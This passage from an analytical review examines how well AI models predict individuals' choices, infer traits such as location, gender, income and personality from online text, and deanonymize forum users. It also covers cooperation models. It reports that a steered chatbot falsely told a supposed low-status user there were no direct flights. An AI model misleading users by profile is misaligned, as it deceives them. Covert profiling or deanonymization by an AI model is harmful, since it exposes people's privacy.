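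These tests measure accuracy about individuals, since Centaur has to predict what a particular person did next, but it is hard to say how much it learns about that person. The specialised models it was compared with used one set of parameters for everyone. If someone is unusually slow to give up on a losing machine, Centaur can adjust its predictions after seeing their first twenty choices, while a specialised model still uses the average learning speed. Psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately, so the comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage. Centaur also gets no information about age, personality or income. Binz and colleagues say that data on individual differences are neglected in the current collection, and they hope to add them.

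### Does Centaur use the instructions?

Centaur could do well on these tests without understanding the tasks. If someone has pressed J in 40 of the last 50 trials, J is a good guess for the next one, whatever the experiment is about.

Researchers at Zhejiang University tested Centaur in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* by changing its input text. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*, they used three altered conditions, the first of which removed the task instructions and left only the account of what happened. They concluded that Centaur had probably overfitted, meaning it had learned patterns in the answers without understanding what the tasks required. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises a similar suspicion, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns that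 hidden regularities in the training data may account for part of the model's success.

"Overfitting" may be the wrong word, because a model that had only memorised its training data would predict new people badly, and Centaur predicts them well. The first two rows of the table can't rule out a shortcut such as "people tend to repeat themselves", which would work for new people too, and for a story about carpets as well as one about spaceships. The result of the test with three machines is somewhat harder to explain by such a shortcut, but repetition helps there as well.

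A shortcut may be enough to predict someone who keeps facing the same situation. But it will fail when the situation changes and the person's past choices no longer show what they will do, as in the last round of the ten-round game in the previous section.

### Playing a whole session alone

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur on both in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

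One of their tasks has two slot machines. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the rates swap without warning after trial 50. Suppose someone picks the first machine through trial 55 and the second after that. A rule that predicts the same choice as last time will be wrong only once in 99 predictions. If the same rule plays by itself, it never switches.

Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted the next choice better than plain Llama did, though the choices in this test came from a simulated learner, not people. But when each model played the task alone, Llama adapted to the swap more convincingly. In some of its 32 runs, Centaur stayed with the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to pick at random.

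The horizon task gives people either one free choice between slot machines or six. People who have six choices left are more willing to try the machine they know less about, since they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted participants' choices about as well as the specialised model did. But when Centaur did the task itself, having six choices didn't make it try the less familiar machine more often, and unlike people, it didn't get better at finding the best machine over the six choices. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, it predicted people's choices less well than the specialised model for that test, and when it did the test itself, it made many more mistakes than people do.

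Simulations in the original article point the other way. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play the horizon task alone, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. Their statistical test treated any difference of less than three points as equivalent, a generous margin that slightly exceeds the standard deviation among the participants. They also found that Centaur explored unfamiliar machines about as much as people do.

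Both results can be right. Binz and colleagues measured total earnings and overall exploration, while Namazova and colleagues examined how choices changed during play, and players can reach the same total through different choices. In a further task, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's runs reproduced the population's mix of learning styles, which is distributional accuracy. But the order of events matters when forecasting a long relationship between two people. If the simulation wrongly has a player defect in round three, the partner may retaliate in round four, and everything after that will be wrong too.

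Simulated sessions may still be good enough for studying people in general. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of decision-making from experiments on simulated participants. Centaur simulated 25 participants per experiment, each making about 96 choices. The researchers tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and report that theories built from simulated data can generalise to humans. The tests used how often people chose each option in a pair, so a theory could succeed without predicting any one person's choices.

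Some cognitive scientists object to Centaur on other grounds. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur does the same task in all 160 experiments, continuing a text, so it can't be a general theory of how people perform different tasks. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that good predictions don't explain the mind, though it praises the researchers for bringing so much data into one format. Both objections matter much less for predicting what a customer will do next than for developing a theory of cognition, and *Zenons Demon* accepts that such models may predict behaviour more and more accurately.

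### Twenty models on twelve tasks

Huang and colleagues used BehaviorBench, discussed in the first section, to test 20 models. Most were general language models. The others, which had extra training on human behaviour, were Centaur, four versions of Socrates (trained on social-science surveys) and OSim-8B (trained on conversations and role-play, among other things). The benchmark's games come from the MobLab classroom platform, and its survey answers from a 50-question personality test.

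Eight of the twelve tasks measure the accuracy of predictions about individual people. For games, the measure is the average error on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the model predicts | From what | Best result | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move in a game | Same person's earlier rounds | error 17.7 (Claude Opus 5) | 23.3 |
| First move in a game | Same person's moves in other games | error 24.8 (Socrates-Qwen-14B-DPO) | 29.3 |
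| A survey answer, out of five | Demographics | 32.4% correct (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 24.7% |
| A survey answer | Answers to earlier questions | 43.1% correct (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 33.1% |
| A survey answer | Answers to the other 49 questions | 49.0% correct (Claude Opus 5) | 36.1% |
| A personality score | Demographics | error 6.3 points (Claude Opus 5) | 9.8 |
| A personality score | The other four personality scores | error 6.0 points (Claude Opus 5) | 9.3 |
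| Age | Five personality scores | error 9.1 years (Claude Opus 5) | 10.6 |

In the other four tasks, models simulate a population's first moves in a game, play a guessing game against recorded human players, reconstruct the steps of research papers, and answer questions from an economics contest. No model won more than 17% of the guessing games.

Across all tasks, Claude Opus 5 ranked first at predicting individuals and third at predicting distributions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second on individuals and first on distributions. Centaur ranked second on distributions but only 18th on individuals. The standard deviation of its answers was 93% of the human figure, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general models, because those models tend to give similar answers for different people.

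Part of Centaur's low rank on individuals reflects how it was trained more than how much it knows about them, as results from Socrates show. Some versions of Socrates were trained to imitate the recorded answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and others to prefer the recorded answer to an alternative (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). When predicting the first move in a new game, the DPO version built on the Qwen model has an individual error of 21.9, compared with 28.7 for the SFT version. The SFT version is better at predicting distributions, with a distance of 9.8 compared with 17.6. These averages leave out the prisoner's dilemma, where the SFT version gave no readable answers.

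We would expect this pattern if neither version has much information about the person. One tends to give a typical answer, and the other answers like a randomly selected member of the population. As the previous section showed, guessing with a random person's choice gives an error up to about 1.4 times as large as guessing with the typical choice for a bell-shaped distribution, and here the ratio is 1.3. Centaur's individual error would probably be smaller if the researchers used the median of many of its answers instead of a single one.

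Huang and colleagues also tried to improve both kinds of accuracy at once. They trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B, on 649,394 examples from eleven kinds of task, then tested them on different people. Distributional accuracy improved by 46% to 63%, but individual accuracy improved by only 4.0% to 12.3%. The researchers suggest that the training mainly taught the models how people in general respond to a situation, and much less how a specific person does. Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove, because people don't always make the same choice twice.

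### Are the models better than guessing?

The main results include no score for guessing that everyone is average, but for some tasks we can work one out.

When Claude Opus 4.6 predicted people's first move in the prisoner's dilemma from their moves in other games, it was wrong more often than if it had predicted the more common move for everybody. Its individual error was 56.1 and its distributional distance was 54.3. Because the game has only two moves, the error is the percentage of wrong predictions, and the distance is the difference between the predicted and actual rates of cooperation. The model's two kinds of mistake (predicting cooperation for defectors and defection for cooperators) therefore add up to 56.1% of all predictions and differ by 54.3 percentage points, so the more common kind makes up 55.2% of all predictions. At least 55.2% of people must have made the move that the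 model failed to predict in those cases, so predicting that move for everybody would have been wrong at most 44.8% of the time.

The best of the 20 models was wrong 44.0% of the time, so data on how people behaved in other games, including games about generosity and trust, barely helped the models predict whether those people would cooperate. Once the models could see earlier rounds of the same game, the lowest error rate fell to 22.6%. We don't know how much better that is, if at all, than simply predicting that people will repeat their last move.

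The results are similar for the game that measures risk-taking, in which players decide how many boxes to open, knowing that one contains a bomb that destroys their winnings. The lowest individual error among the 20 models in predicting this choice from other games was 17.7. Three models shared that score, and their distributional distances were almost the same, at 17.6 or 17.7. They were probably giving nearly everyone the same answer, which makes the two measures nearly equal. In the first section, a model that predicted $3 for every dictator scored 2 on both.

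By a rough estimate, guessing the mean personality score for everyone would miss by about 5.7 points, while the best models missed by 6.3 and 6.0. The estimate relies on Huang and colleagues' resampling of the human scores, in which the new samples differed from the original by 0.65 points on average. For bell-shaped scores with standard deviation σ and a sample of n people, this difference should be about 1.28σ/√n. If the 1,000 test cases divide evenly among the five personality traits, n is 200 and σ is about 7.2 points, which gives the 5.7-point error. The estimate could easily be off by a point, but it provides no evidence that the models do better than guessing the mean.

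These three trait tasks give the models demographics or other personality scores, and none requires them to infer what a person is like from how they played a game. Even if models do well on these tasks, BehaviorBench leaves largely untested whether they can infer hidden traits from behaviour, which is the first step of the worrying scenario.

### Swapping people's choices

*Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (Aguiar, 2026) uses a more direct test, giving the model another person's record, and reports much more encouraging results for individual prediction.

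The data come from 1,000 American adults who filled in 26 price lists. A price list is a series of choices between two options, one of which gets better with each row. For example, the first row might offer a lottery ticket or $1, and the second the same ticket or $2. The person's answer is the row where they switch from one option to the other. Aguiar sorted the lists into eight domains, including known risks, losses, waiting for money, and dividing money between oneself and others.

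The model, Google's TabFM, is a general tool for predicting missing entries in tables. Google trained it on artificial tables, and Aguiar didn't train it further, so it is not a behaviour foundation model. To predict a person's answer to one list, it receives that person's answers to other lists, along with 100 other participants' answers to both that list and the others. It has to work out from those examples how answers to different lists are related.

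In the main test, Aguiar hid one whole domain for each of 100 people and fixed the procedure before looking at their answers.

| Basis for the prediction | Average error | Within two rows |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own choices in other domains | 3.54 rows | 50.0% |
| The typical answer for everyone | 4.29 rows | 40.5% |
| Choices shuffled between people | 4.55 rows | 32.0% |

TabFM's error was 17.4% lower than that of the typical answer. With only 100 people, the size of the gain is uncertain (95% interval of about 7% to 28%).

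For the last row of the table, Aguiar shuffled the answers to each list separately among the participants. Each list kept the same spread of answers, but the answers TabFM received for "one person" now came from many different people. If its advantage had come from knowing how people in general fill in such lists, shuffling would have made no difference. Instead the advantage disappeared, and the predictions became less accurate than guessing the typical answer, presumably because the model treated different people's answers as one person's. So the gain must have come from the relationship between a person's choices in one domain and the same person's choices in another.

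A 17.4% reduction in average error is fairly large for individual prediction. If predictions and answers are normally distributed, a correlation of r between them multiplies the average error by √(1 − r²). The reduction then corresponds to r ≈ 0.56, with a range of about 0.37 to 0.70 given the uncertainty. This conversion is rough because answers to price lists aren't normally distributed.

A second analysis hid one list at a time and left the other 25 visible, including similar ones. The error for all 1,000 people was 2.19 rows, compared with 4.10 when the prediction was simply the typical answer among the 100 example participants. Removing the profile, which covers traits such as age, education, income and reasoning ability, raised the error only to 2.22. With the profile alone, the error was 4.23, worse than predicting the typical answer. Five earlier choices lowered it to 3.49. For this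 kind of behaviour, a handful of a person's choices improved predictions more than the full profile did.

The foundation model contributed little to predicting individuals. Extra Trees, an older method that combines many decision trees, had an error of 2.28 with the same information. Accurate prediction depended mainly on having a good record of each person, and anyone with such a record could use a standard tool.

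These results also may not generalise far. Five of the eight domains involve lotteries or other gambles, so predicting one domain from the others often means predicting one sort of gamble from another. When Aguiar hid each domain for all 1,000 people, TabFM reduced the average error in seven of the eight. But for choices about dividing money with others, which come closest to cooperation, the typical answer was within two rows of the person's actual answer more often than TabFM's prediction was. TabFM also needs examples of how other people answered the same list. Without them, its error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.277, almost the same as the 0.281 for the typical answer. All the answers come from one study, so they don't show that a person would choose the same way a year later.

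Aguiar also argues that a single utility function can account for choices in all eight domains. A simple formula applied to TabFM's internal numbers kept 85% of TabFM's improvement over predicting the typical answer, and 78% when the formula was fitted without the domain it had to predict. This is evidence of common structure in people's choices, but it doesn't identify their motives in the sense of the previous section. The formula predicts a person's preferred answer, and the utility of other answers falls with their distance from that prediction, so a person who shares money out of kindness can have the same utility function as one who shares it out of guilt.

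### Interviews and digital twins

Asking people about their lives might improve predictions further if a good record matters more than the model. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. The model's answers matched participants' answers 85% as well as participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

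Dividing by people's own consistency is fair, since no model can be expected to predict answers that people change at random. But the resulting score can be high even when a model has no information about individuals. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question, and everyone gives the same answer two weeks later 90% of the time. A model that always predicts yes would score 80/90, or 89%. The comparison with agents given only demographic information, which scored 71%, is therefore more informative. The interviews added about 14 points, so they did give the model some information about individuals.

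Researchers have since tested "digital twins", language models that receive a person's answers to many earlier questions and then answer new questions in that person's place. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Tianyi Peng and colleagues, compared twins with their human counterparts in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was about 0.2. The detailed personal data helped the twins capture some differences between people but did little to improve predictions of individuals' exact answers. The twins' answers also varied less than people's.

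By the formula in the first section, a correlation of 0.2 is enough to guess correctly 56% of the time whether someone is above or below the median. It would lower the average error by only about 2%, far less than in the price-list study. The questions may explain this difference more than the models do. The price lists resemble each other, and someone who answers one cautiously is more likely to answer the next cautiously. The new studies often asked about things that the earlier questions hardly covered, and in those cases even several hundred answers from the same person were of limited use.

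## Inferring traits from text and online activity

The people who filled in price lists or gave two-hour interviews in the previous section knew that researchers were studying them. Most behavioural data is instead left behind by everyday activity, such as pressing Like on a band's page, asking strangers for advice or getting a chatbot to rewrite an email. The review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* notes that personality researchers call such traces "behavioural residue". Anyone who could infer traits from them would need neither a test nor the person's help. The scores below measure accuracy about individuals, but the studies differ a lot in what counts as the right answer.

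### Facebook Likes

Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published the best-known early study in 2013. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* summarises their method. They built a table with a row for each Facebook user and a column for each of about 55,000 Likes, and put a 1 wherever the user had liked the item. A regression on the raw table would need 55,000 coefficients, and many of them would depend on a handful of people. The researchers therefore reduced the table to 100 dimensions with singular value decomposition, which approximates a table M as a product of three smaller ones:

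M ≈ U·S·Vᵀ

Each row of U contains 100 numbers that describe a person, each row of V contains 100 numbers that describe an item, and S contains a weight for each dimension. Items that appeal to the same people get similar numbers. If many users like both a hiking page and a camping page, someone who has liked only the camping page will get similar numbers to someone who has liked only the hiking page, even though they share no Likes.

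The last step is a regression on a person's 100 numbers:

predicted trait = b₀ + b₁u₁ + … + b₁₀₀u₁₀₀

To estimate the coefficients, researchers need people who have shared their Likes and taken a personality test. They can then apply the formula to people who have not taken the test.

In 2015, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a model's predictions from Facebook Likes with personality questionnaires that participants' Facebook friends filled in about them. The model's predictions agreed better with the participants' own answers than the friends' ratings did. But the model was trained to predict how people describe themselves, and a friend may notice things that a person would rather not report. Closer agreement with the participants' answers therefore doesn't quite mean that the model's predictions were more accurate than the friends' ratings.

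A later meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues pooled studies of several kinds of social media data. According to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, the average correlations with the Big Five traits were 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for openness, 0.35 for conscientiousness, 0.33 for neuroticism and 0.29 for agreeableness. By the formula in the first section, a model with these correlations would correctly place 59% to 63% of people above or below the median, depending on the trait.

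Income is about as predictable. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) used the Likes and posts of 2,623 Americans to predict their incomes, and the predictions correlated with actual income at up to 0.43. Adding the Facebook data to socio-demographic variables explained a further 6% to 16% of the variation in income.

### Facts about people from what they write

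A model that predicts traits from Likes must first be trained on many people's Likes and test results. Language models don't need that data, because they have already learned from their training text how people of different ages and places write. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave GPT-4 a person's Reddit comments and asked it to guess eight attributes. In one illustration, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

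The researchers tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. It got 97.8% right for sex, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age and 62.5% for income.

The researchers didn't know the users' real details, so they read the comments themselves and wrote down what they could work out, with help from search engines and the names of the forums. They kept only the answers they were fairly sure of, which left 1,066 labels, about a quarter of the 4,160 needed to cover eight attributes for 520 people. The 85.5% is therefore how often GPT-4 agreed with human profilers when the profilers had found a clue. It doesn't show how well the model would do on everyone else. The study does show that GPT-4 can replace a human profiler at about a hundredth of the cost.

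Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used a better measure of the truth, which was what people reported about themselves. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age, gender and country. They removed messages in which users stated demographic details about themselves, then asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer those details from the rest. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a group's members that the model identifies with how often it is right when it names that group, and a perfect score is 1.

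| Attribute | Most common answer for everyone | Conventional machine-learning model | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group (four) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Converted into plain accuracy, Llama's score for gender was about 76%, while answering "male" every time would have scored 66%. For age, Llama was hardly better than the conventional model. Its high score for country was partly due to easy clues, since most Brazilians could be identified by their Portuguese. Zaman and Garimella expect that stronger models might infer more.

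The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, often because they had asked about technical subjects, and it placed many Nigerians and Pakistanis who wrote fluent English in the United States or Britain. It didn't correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Much of this inference is therefore guessing based on what is typical of people who write about such things, and it fails for people who aren't typical.

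The researchers also compared ChatGPT histories with search and video histories for 212 of the Indian participants. ChatGPT histories were the best source for inferring education (0.78) and voting preference (0.52), Google searches for income (0.62), and YouTube searches for religion (0.83). Even the best score for voting preference, the attribute closest to a person's values, was low.

### Who wrote it

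A model can sometimes also identify the writer, which lets someone connect an anonymous record to everything else known about that person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) searched about 89,000 accounts on the technology forum Hacker News for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. One language model summarised each account's posts. The system then picked the 100 summaries most similar to each LinkedIn profile, and other language models chose the most likely match and rated their confidence in it.

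With its confidence threshold set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the people. An older method, which needs structured data such as lists of employers and cities, found 0.1%. These users had linked to their LinkedIn pages from their Hacker News profiles, so the researchers knew the correct matches, and they removed the links before the test. But people who publish such a link are probably careless about other clues too. Every person in the test also had an account on the forum. If most of the people someone searches for have none, far more of the matches will be false.

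People are also easier to match when there is more text to compare. In a test on Reddit users' comments about films, the system found 3.1% of people whose two sets of comments had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more in common, when 90% of its matches were correct.

### Personality

Scores for personality are much lower than those for country or gender. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) reports that Big Five scores guessed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from Facebook posts had an average correlation of 0.29 with self-reports. This is slightly below the figure from the meta-analysis of social media data, but the models had not been trained on people's test results. A model trained on over 3 million job interview transcripts averaged 0.37, according to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026).

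A chatbot can also ask questions that help it infer someone's personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a GPT-4 chatbot told to draw out personality-relevant information reached an average correlation of 0.44, which corresponds to placing 65% of people on the right side of the median. Ordinary chatbots don't normally question users this way, but an operator could easily add such questioning without telling them.

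The results from ordinary ChatGPT use are harder to judge. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) analysed over 62,000 chats from 668 American and British users. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) gives the study's accuracy as up to 60%. How good that is depends on how each trait was divided into categories. If each trait splits people into two equal halves, 60% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, in line with the other studies. It would be much more impressive with three equal groups, where guessing gets 33%.

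Other attempts have largely failed. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three language models transcripts of interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The participants had also taken a ten-question personality test in the same session, and 518 had complete scores. The highest correlation between the models' estimates and the test scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness. No other trait exceeded 0.15, and some correlations were negative. Agreement on the exact scores was barely better than chance.

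The results may have been worse because the test had only two questions per trait, which adds noise and lowers every correlation, and because the models were fairly small. Still, these limitations are unlikely to hide a strong ability. One model gave almost the same scores when the researchers ran it again, with a reliability above 0.8 for every trait. A company that checks only whether its personality scores are repeatable could easily mistake them for accurate ones.

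Studies sometimes report much higher figures because they use a different measure of the trait. *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* reports average correlations of 0.74 with research assistants' ratings of applicants' essays and 0.62 with admission officers' ratings. But those raters had read the same essays, so the model learned to predict the impression an essay makes on a reader. Applicants can shape that impression on purpose, and the correlations don't measure whether it is accurate.

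### The user model inside a chatbot

In all these studies, somebody asked for the inference. A chatbot might also infer its user's traits without being asked, as part of generating its reply. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such inferences inside Llama 2 Chat, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta.

As this model reads a conversation, each of its layers turns every piece of text into 5,120 numbers, called activations. A linear probe takes these numbers, x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

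p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x))

The researchers fit the probe's weights θ on conversations with users whose age, gender, education or socioeconomic status is known. If the probe then predicts one of these attributes accurately in new conversations, the activations must contain information about it.

Chen and colleagues had language models write thousands of conversations with role-played users, then trained probes to identify the users' traits from a model's activations. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations they hadn't been trained on. The researchers had ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", so in a sense they asked the model for the trait. A second set of probes used only the activations at the end of the user's last message and was still right 91% to 96% of the time.

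However, the users' attributes can be inferred from the text alone. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier on the same conversations, using counts of short text sequences and none of the model's activations, and it scored 92% to 98%. The role-play instructions had required the conversation to reflect the user's attribute. Garg concludes that the probe scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model has an internal picture of the user. By contrast, when Garg examined probes that detect whether a statement is true, they reached 97% on a test where text counts did no better than chance.

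Changing the activations provides stronger evidence. While the model was answering a question, Chen and colleagues added a multiple of the second probes' weights to its activations, which pushed it towards treating the user as, for example, richer or poorer. They asked 30 questions per attribute, and GPT-4 could tell which answer was meant for which kind of user in 93% to 100% of cases. In one example, the chatbot offered direct flights to Hawaii, but claimed there were none after the researchers set the user's status to low. So the model contains something like a setting for the kind of user it is talking to, which affects its answers. The experiment doesn't show how accurately the model adjusts that setting by itself in a normal conversation.

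A study with 19 real people does not settle this. The probes' average accuracy for age, gender and education reached 78% after six turns of conversation, but all 19 participants were adults with a degree, and 11 were women. Answering "adult, college-educated, woman" for everyone would have given an average accuracy of at least 82%.

### When the trait is rare

Even a fairly accurate test will be wrong about most of the people it singles out if few people have the trait. Suppose 10% of people are unusually prone to gambling, and a model classifies 80% of them correctly and also 80% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, 100 have the trait and the model flags 80 of them. The other 900 don't have it, but the model flags 20% of those as well, which is 180 people. It has then flagged 260 people and is wrong about 180 of them, or 69%. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

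p(trait | flag) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31

A model that never flagged anyone would be useless, but its overall accuracy would be 90%, compared with 80% for this model. For half of this model's flags to be correct, it would have to be right 90% of the time in both groups.

The flag is still informative, since it raises the probability from 10% to 31%. A second flag from an independent test of the same quality would raise it to 64%. But two models that read the same posts are not independent. If both flag anyone who writes about poker as having a gambling problem, the second flag adds almost no information.

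### Facts, personality and motives

Success at inferring a person's country or age is no evidence that a model can infer their motives. Country and age have definite answers and often leave direct clues, such as a currency, a slang word or a reference to school exams. A self-reported personality score is a person's own summary of how they usually behave, and no single post contains it. A motive, as the term is used here, belongs to a particular choice.

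Suppose a woman often posts about volunteering at a food bank in Leeds. A model can easily infer where she lives, and it might guess that she would score above average on agreeableness. But her posts may leave her motive as unclear as that of the helpful colleague in the first section.

Traits also predict behaviour imperfectly. If social media data correlate with conscientiousness at 0.35, and conscientiousness correlates with job performance at 0.25, as in the example from the first section, the data predict performance through that trait with a correlation of 0.35 × 0.25, or about 0.09. This would let us guess correctly 53% of the time whether someone performs above the median. The data could predict performance better in other ways, but those predictions wouldn't depend on inferring the trait.

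None of these studies tested whether a model could infer from someone's text the motive behind what that person did. A proper test would need writing from people who had also made choices that distinguish one motive from another, as in the games designed to separate greed from risk aversion. It would also have to account for people who write for an audience, because someone who wants a reputation for generosity has good reason to post what a generous person would.

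## Predicting cooperation in repeated games

Predicting cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can mean predicting a player's next move from the history so far, the path of a whole relationship, or average cooperation in a group that nobody has observed. If colleagues cover each other's shifts, for example, their manager might want to know whether one of them will agree to the next swap, whether an arrangement between two of them will last all year, or how often people will swap shifts in an office that hasn't opened yet. The first two predictions require accuracy about individuals. The group average requires accuracy only about a population, and it takes the least data to predict because much of it follows from the payoffs and the chance of another round.

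### When cooperation pays

As before, mutual cooperation pays 1 per round, g is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Suppose a player is certain that her partner plays Grim, which never forgives a defection. If she always cooperates, she earns 1 per round for an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds. If she defects at once, she earns 1 + g and then nothing. Cooperating is at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which gives

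δ ≥ g/(1 + g)

Above this threshold, cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which one will occur. The threshold doesn't depend on the loss l, because a player who is certain that her partner will cooperate has no reason to fear being exploited.

Real players do have reason to fear it. Suppose she thinks her partner is equally likely to play Grim or Always Defect. If she plays Grim, she earns 1/(1 − δ) in one case and −l in the other. If she always defects, she earns 1 + g or 0. The two strategies do equally well when 1/(1 − δ) = 1 + g + l, or δ = (g + l)/(1 + g + l). The economists Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo proposed measuring how far a game lies above or below this point:

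Δ = δ − (g + l)/(1 + g + l)

With g = l = 1, cooperation can be an equilibrium from δ = 0.50, but Δ is positive only from δ = 0.67. Against this half-and-half population, Always Defect earns an average of 1 at any δ. Grim earns 0.75 at δ = 0.60, 1.5 at δ = 0.75, where Δ is about 0.08, and 4.5 at δ = 0.90, where Δ is about 0.23. The equal split is a simple way to combine the value of cooperation with its risk, not a realistic description of a population.

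Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder checked this measure against 161 laboratory sessions from 17 papers, with 2,612 participants and 232,298 choices. People cooperated 10.5% of the time in games where cooperation can't be an equilibrium. In games where it can be one, they cooperated 18.6% of the time when Δ was negative and 53.6% when it was positive. So cooperation was only slightly more common where it was merely a possible equilibrium, and far more common where it was also a reasonable choice for someone unsure what their partner would do. These are population averages, and even with a positive Δ, people defected almost half the time.

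### A learning model with six parameters

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder then built a model to predict cooperation in a session, in which a group of people play a series of supergames with changing partners. All the simulated players are alike at the start. Each begins a supergame by cooperating with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(α + β·Δ + E)))

where α is a general tendency to cooperate, β is the direct effect of Δ, and E is the player's experience, which starts at zero. After each supergame, experience changes to

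E(new) = E(old) + λ·a·V

Here V is the player's total payoff in that supergame, λ is the speed of learning, and a is 1 if the player opened with cooperation and −1 if they opened with defection. A player who did well after an opening move becomes more likely to make it again.

In the model, learning affects only the opening move. In later rounds, players respond to the previous round with fixed probabilities. They cooperate 99.5% of the time after mutual cooperation, 35.5% after only one player defects, and 1.2% after mutual defection. These three probabilities and α, β and λ are the six parameters. In the data, the corresponding rates were 96.6%, between 31% and 33%, and 5.2%. They varied little from game to game, whereas opening cooperation averaged 32% in games with Δ up to 0.13 and 70% in games with higher Δ.

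The estimates were α = −0.268, β = 1.291 and λ = 0.182. In the game with g = l = 1 and δ = 0.75, a new player opens with cooperation 46% of the time. If she and her partner cooperate for four rounds, she earns 4, and the probability that she opens the next supergame with cooperation rises to 64%. If she defects on a cooperator and both then defect, she earns 2, and the probability falls to 37%. If she cooperates and her partner exploits her once before both defect, she loses 1, and the probability falls to 42%.

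Raising δ to 0.90 hardly changes the share of new players who open with cooperation, which is now 51%. But a successful relationship lasts ten rounds on average, and one such success raises the probability of opening with cooperation to 86%. In the model, therefore, most of the effect of δ comes through what players experience. By the last supergame of a session, learning accounts for about 88% of the predicted variation in opening moves between games.

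### Forecasting a group nobody has observed

The researchers predicted each session by simulating a population of these learners, without using data on how the real participants behaved. They compared the result with several machine-learning methods that predict cooperation directly from the game's features. The table converts the squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

| Forecast of average cooperation | New session | New range of Δ | Second half of a session, from first halves of others |
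|---|---|---|---|
| Same average for every session | 22.7 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Straight line based on Δ | 13.7 | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12.0 | 15.3 | 15.9 |
| Learning model | 11.7 | 13.3 | 14.8 |

The learning model predicted new sessions more accurately than the best machine-learning method, but the difference was not statistically significant. It compared better when it had to extrapolate. It was significantly more accurate in predicting the second halves of sessions, and in an unfamiliar range of Δ it significantly beat every method except one, which it narrowly failed to beat.

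An error of 12 to 15 points leaves little room for improvement, because sessions with identical payoffs and continuation probability differ from each other with a standard deviation of about 12 points in the first half and 14 in the second. The researchers also gave the model the actual length of each supergame, which helps predict some of these differences. Chance determines those lengths, so someone making a forecast in advance wouldn't know them.

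This variation may persist for a very long time. The researchers simulated groups of 14 players over 10,000 supergames, compared with a median of 21 in the real sessions. In a game with Δ = 0.11, the middle 90% of simulated groups ended with cooperation rates between 0% and 79%. The range was 54% to 100% at Δ = 0.36 and 0% to 4% at Δ = −0.32.

For the game with Δ = 0.11, the range narrowed to 15% to 64% with 100 players per group, and to 24% to 60% with 1,000. It shrank to between 44% and 49% only when every supergame in these large groups also lasted exactly the expected number of rounds. The uncertainty therefore comes from chance in the early moves, the pairings and the lengths of the games. All the simulated players have the same known parameters, so more information about their characters would not improve the forecast. Real people, however, may stop learning or change in ways the model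 leaves out.

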